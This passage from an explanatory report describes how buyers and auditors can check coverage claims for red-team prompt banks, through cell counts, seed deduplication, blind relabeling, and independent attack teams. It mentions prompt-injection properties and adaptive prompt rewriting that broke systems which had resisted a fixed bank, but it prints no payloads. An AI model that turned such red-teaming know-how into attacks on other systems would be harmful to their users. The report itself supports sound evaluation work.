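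When a judge wrongly flags acceptable responses from both the system and the reference, the ratio of their measured violation rates moves toward 1. Suppose a system truly fails 2% of the time and the reference 1%, so the ratio should be 2 and the grade "Fair". A judge that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable responses would report rates of about 5.8% and 4.9%. The ratio would then be about 1.2 and the grade "Good". The system would still rank below the reference, but the difference would look much smaller than it is. Grades from different years aren't directly comparable either, since Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve.

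A single judge may still treat two systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful response but rarely made that mistake with other models. Checking the judge against a labeled sample from each system would reveal such a problem.

Running one bank on several systems under fixed conditions ranks the systems on that bank, but it doesn't rank banks. If a tester instead ran two banks on one system, the bank with the higher failure rate would only be harder for that system. It wouldn't necessarily have broader coverage, since a thousand copies of a single attack that always works would produce a 100% failure rate while filling only one cell.

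## How an outsider can check a coverage claim

Checking a coverage claim means examining the bank itself. Anyone with the time can do this for public benchmarks, as Iyer and colleagues did when they sorted three of them into a grid. The publisher of a commercial bank decides what outsiders may see, but a buyer can still ask for evidence before signing a contract. Recent guidance on AI testing gives some idea of what to ask for.

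### What the guidance recommends

Most of this guidance is voluntary, and much of it is written for people who run tests, not people who build prompt banks. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It is meant mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems.

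In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, built on that draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, acknowledge what they leave out and, where possible, read the test items themselves. If a program scores the responses, it advises them to compare a representative sample of the scores with human judgments. This advice would help someone checking a prompt bank, but the document's scope excludes red-team testing and advice on building new tests.

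In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, wants evaluators to describe their datasets in as much detail as is safe, including the kinds of questions, the languages and the date of creation. The post doesn't mention counts per category. China's standard gives a minimum number of questions for each risk, but only as a recommendation.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) describes eight phases for testing a system, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, and emphasizes reproducible findings. A buyer could use it to judge how a vendor runs its tests, which is separate from what the vendor's stored prompts cover.

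Formal standards define coverage more than they explain how to check it. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 ties coverage to a list of specified items, so a buyer can reasonably ask any publisher for that list. In 2025 NIST outlined a broader framework for testing AI, which it intends to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. Such standards bind a company only if a law or contract refers to them. The closest thing to a rule may be the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, according to the network, requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. But that requirement applies to developers testing their own models, and signing the code is voluntary.

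NIST (2026) took comments until October on a draft of AI 200-2, a framework for AI testing. NIST also opened another draft for comment until February 22 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). It covers how much AI adds to what people can do, so it is less relevant to prompt banks.

Researchers' checklists are more specific about coverage. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to have a limitations section that names the risks covered, the risks excluded and the assumptions about how people will use the system. Their example is a jailbreak benchmark that openly excludes multi-turn manipulation. They also want publishers to call a result an "observed frequency", not a "probability", because it describes particular prompts and not safety in general.

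The nine properties that Chang and colleagues use to describe prompt injections can also serve as a checklist. A buyer marks the values of each property that matter for its product and asks how many tests the bank has for each value. For example, an email assistant that reads messages from strangers and keeps long-term memories needs tests that a simple document summarizer doesn't.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil-rights and civil-society organizations asked NIST to require evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect discrimination, and to support new benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and healthcare. The Alliance based the letter partly on its own tests of AI housing recommendations. Because the guidance is voluntary, such a requirement would bind only the organizations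 that adopt it. But a buyer could write that requirement, or one for counts per cell, into a contract.

### Settling the wording and getting the counts

If a vendor advertises "100,000 prompts, 20 industries, 50 tactics", the auditor and the vendor should agree in writing on what this means before the auditor opens the file. Otherwise, the vendor can respond to a bad result by saying it meant something else.

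When a vendor claims to cover 20 industries and 50 tactics, the most important question is whether every tactic appears in every industry or each tactic and industry merely appears somewhere. Pairing every industry with every tactic gives 20 × 50 = 1,000 cells, but a bank could include all 20 industries and all 50 tactics while filling only 50 of them. The auditor should also get a definition of each industry and tactic, agree on a minimum number of prompts per cell, and note what the claim omits, which here is harms. Adding AILuminate's 12 hazard categories would raise the number of cells to 12,000.

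The vendor then gives the auditor a frozen copy of the file and a table of prompts per cell. It also publishes the file's hash, a short code computed from the contents. Changing even one character would change the code, so the vendor can't quietly swap prompts later.

In this invented case, 250 of the table's 1,000 cells contain prompts, for a coverage of 25%. Every filled cell has at least 100 prompts, so requiring 100 prompts per cell gives the same coverage as requiring one. But all the counts are multiples of 100, which suggests that a program made 100 versions of each request. When the auditor asks, the vendor confirms that it wrote 1,000 seeds, each for one industry and one tactic, and turned each into 100 variants, including the original wording.

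The auditor needs to know how the vendor multiplied the seeds as well as how many there are. A rival could write 50 seeds for each industry, apply all 50 tactics to each seed, and word every result in two ways. The rival would also have 1,000 seeds, 100 variants of each and 100,000 prompts, and could truthfully use the same slogan, but each of the 1,000 cells would contain 50 different seeds. If a cell needs at least ten seeds to count as covered, the rival's coverage would be 100%. The first vendor's could not exceed 10%, because each of its 1,000 seeds is used in only one cell, so at most 100 cells could contain ten.

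### Relabeling a random sample

The auditor, not the vendor, should choose which prompts to read, using random numbers generated after the vendor has published the hash. Suppose the auditor draws 400 prompts and gives them to two experts, who relabel them blind. A prompt passes if both experts choose the vendor's industry and tactic and agree that a system should not comply. If 352 pass, the rate is 88%, and the 95% margin of error is

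1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 0.032

or about 3.2 percentage points. Between 85% and 91% of the file is therefore probably labeled correctly. A smaller sample leaves much more doubt. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

The margin of 3.2 points applies only to the whole file. If the sample were spread evenly, each industry would have 20 prompts and a margin of about 14 points. Reducing that to five points would take about 163 prompts per industry, or 3,260 in all.

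The auditor should also publish why prompts failed. If most of the 48 failures are "healthcare" prompts that mention a hospital but don't test anything specific to healthcare, a hospital would want to know that, whatever the overall rate.

People also notice faults that automatic checks miss. In its housing tests, NFHA used automated scoring but found invented information and faulty prompt templates only when people examined the raw data. In this vendor's bank, a faulty template could spoil one variant of every seed, a total of 1,000 prompts.

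Vendors sometimes have experts check something other than the labels. In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), two cybersecurity professionals reviewed 91 of an AI judge's verdicts and agreed with 94.5% of them. That is useful evidence about the judge, but it doesn't show whether the prompts are labeled correctly. A buyer who reads that experts "validated" a bank should ask which part they checked.

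### Merging copies and recounting the cells

The vendor's records show which seed each prompt came from, so the auditor can easily group the variants by seed. The auditor should still search the seeds for near-duplicates, in case the vendor wrote the same request twice.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 prompts, consisting of 100 variants of each of 1,000 seeds. For checking coverage, it has only 1,000 tests, one per seed. For estimating a failure rate, the effective number of tests depends on how strongly results for variants of the same seed are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the effective number is 100,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 1,980. For a system that fails on 10% of the prompts, the margin of error is then about 1.3 percentage points, whereas treating the prompts as independent would give 0.2.

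With so few seeds, an outsider can afford a better check, which is to have the experts relabel every seed. Hui and colleagues paid roughly $7 per prompt for expert review. At that rate, 1,000 seeds would cost about $7,000, compared with nearly $23,000 for a sample of 3,260 prompts. The earlier sample is still necessary because a program can change a request's meaning when rewording it.

Suppose the experts confirm 874 seeds and the vendor drops the rest.

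| Seeds in the cell | Cells, by the vendor's labels | Cells after relabeling |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 750 | 763 |
| 1 to 9 | 220 | 213 |
| 10 or more | 30 | 24 |

Coverage is now 23.7% if a cell needs at least one seed to count and 2.4% if it needs at least ten. Relabeling barely changed the first figure. A buyer who took the slogan to mean that the bank covers all 1,000 combinations would have expected 100%, and most of the drop from there to 2.4% comes from the 750 cells that never held any prompts. Requiring ten seeds per cell instead of ten prompts then lowers coverage from 25% to 3%, and relabeling lowers it to 2.4%.

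### Sending in a second team

The checks so far apply only to cells on the vendor's own list. To look for gaps in the list, the auditor can hire a team to attack a system without seeing the bank, then check how many of the team's findings the bank covers. Suppose the team finds 40 kinds of failure and the bank has prompts for 26 of them, or 65%. If the 40 are a fair sample of all the kinds of failure there are to find, the bank covers somewhere between 50% and 80% of them. As with any recapture estimate, the team's background and tools should differ from those of the vendor's writers.

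The team should also be free to adapt its attacks. Jannawar built a bank of 279 prompts, using material from attack competitions and published research, and tested several systems with it. Systems that resisted the whole bank failed when a program rewrote prompts over three to five rounds, keeping what worked. A team limited to prepared prompts might have missed the same weaknesses as the bank.

The 14 missing kinds can be more useful to the vendor than the percentage. If nine of them arise only in long conversations, adding single prompts won't cover those nine. The vendor can either build a different sort of test or state that the bank excludes such conversations, as Yu and colleagues recommend.

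### The claim after the audit

The vendor could now defend this claim: "Our bank has 874 separately written single-turn requests, each in 100 variants. The requests fall into 237 of the 1,000 combinations of our 20 industries and 50 tactics, and 24 of those combinations have at least ten requests each." The results of the label check and the second team's search belong next to it, with their margins of error.

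This claim is much less impressive, but it lets a buyer ask how many of the filled cells are relevant to them. A hospital cares about the 50 cells for healthcare, and the 237 filled cells could include only a few of those. The vendor already has the counts, so it can answer in minutes. Even a small project can publish this kind of breakdown. Jannawar's thesis gives prompt counts by type of attack, including 82 for systems that look up documents, and shows which six of OWASP's ten risks the bank addresses.

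### Auditing a secret bank

A publisher can release the list of cells, the number of seeds in each and the hash of the file without revealing any prompts. For datasets too dangerous to release, ISED recommends that the publisher describe how it built and validated the data, and possibly add artificial examples. ISED distinguishes between what the public should see, what trusted bodies such as governments can see under controls, and what a system's developer needs in order to fix problems.

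An outside auditor still has to read real prompts, because published counts depend on the publisher's labels. The auditor can do this on the publisher's computers and take away only the verdicts. The auditor would choose which prompts to read and check the hash, so the publisher couldn't prepare a flattering selection.

Even a small sample can expose a large share of a bank's seeds. A sample of 400 is 0.4% of the invented bank's 100,000 prompts, but it would include variants of about 330 different seeds, a third of those the vendor wrote. If a reviewer leaked the sample, a developer could train a model on a third of the requests. The auditor could reduce this risk by drawing several variants from each of a smaller number of seeds, but the estimate of label quality would be less precise. The publisher could also retire the seeds that reviewers have seen, but would then need to have the replacements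 checked.

A public body could also hold the secret prompts and run the tests. NIST has started a similar program, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It tests models on data they have not been exposed to, beginning with models that handle both images and text. ISED likewise considers impartial third parties well suited to holding back test data. Using a public body removes the vendor's control over access, but its own labels and coverage need the same checks.

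### Who pays

The publisher is the most likely customer for an audit, since it controls access and benefits from a good result. That gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer of the system they test, and an auditor of a prompt bank should likewise disclose its relationship with the publisher. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for AI audits in which auditors also report their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

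Disclosing the conflict doesn't remove it. It would help if the publisher paid the auditor a fixed fee in advance and agreed to let the auditor publish the report whatever the findings. Buyers could also share the cost. In the invented case, reviewing the 400 sampled prompts and 1,000 seeds would cost about $9,800, or $490 each for 20 buyers. The second team's search would probably cost much more, because it would take skilled attackers days or weeks.

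### What an auditor can't confirm

An auditor can see that two seeds differ but can't tell whether their writers worked independently. Drafts and dated records would help, but the vendor controls those too. Leaks are just as hard to rule out. A gap between a model's results on old and new prompts can reveal a leak, but the lack of a gap doesn't prove that the prompts stayed secret.

Published failure rates may also become impossible to reproduce. NFHA warns that a test breaks if a company withdraws the AI model that the evaluator uses as a judge. A later auditor can relabel the saved responses, if the vendor kept them, but can't rerun the original judge.

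Finally, an audit applies to only one version of a bank. If the vendor replaces the oldest quarter of its prompts every three months, none of the audited prompts will be left after a year. The vendor should put the date and the file's hash next to the claim, and pay for a smaller check each time it replaces prompts.
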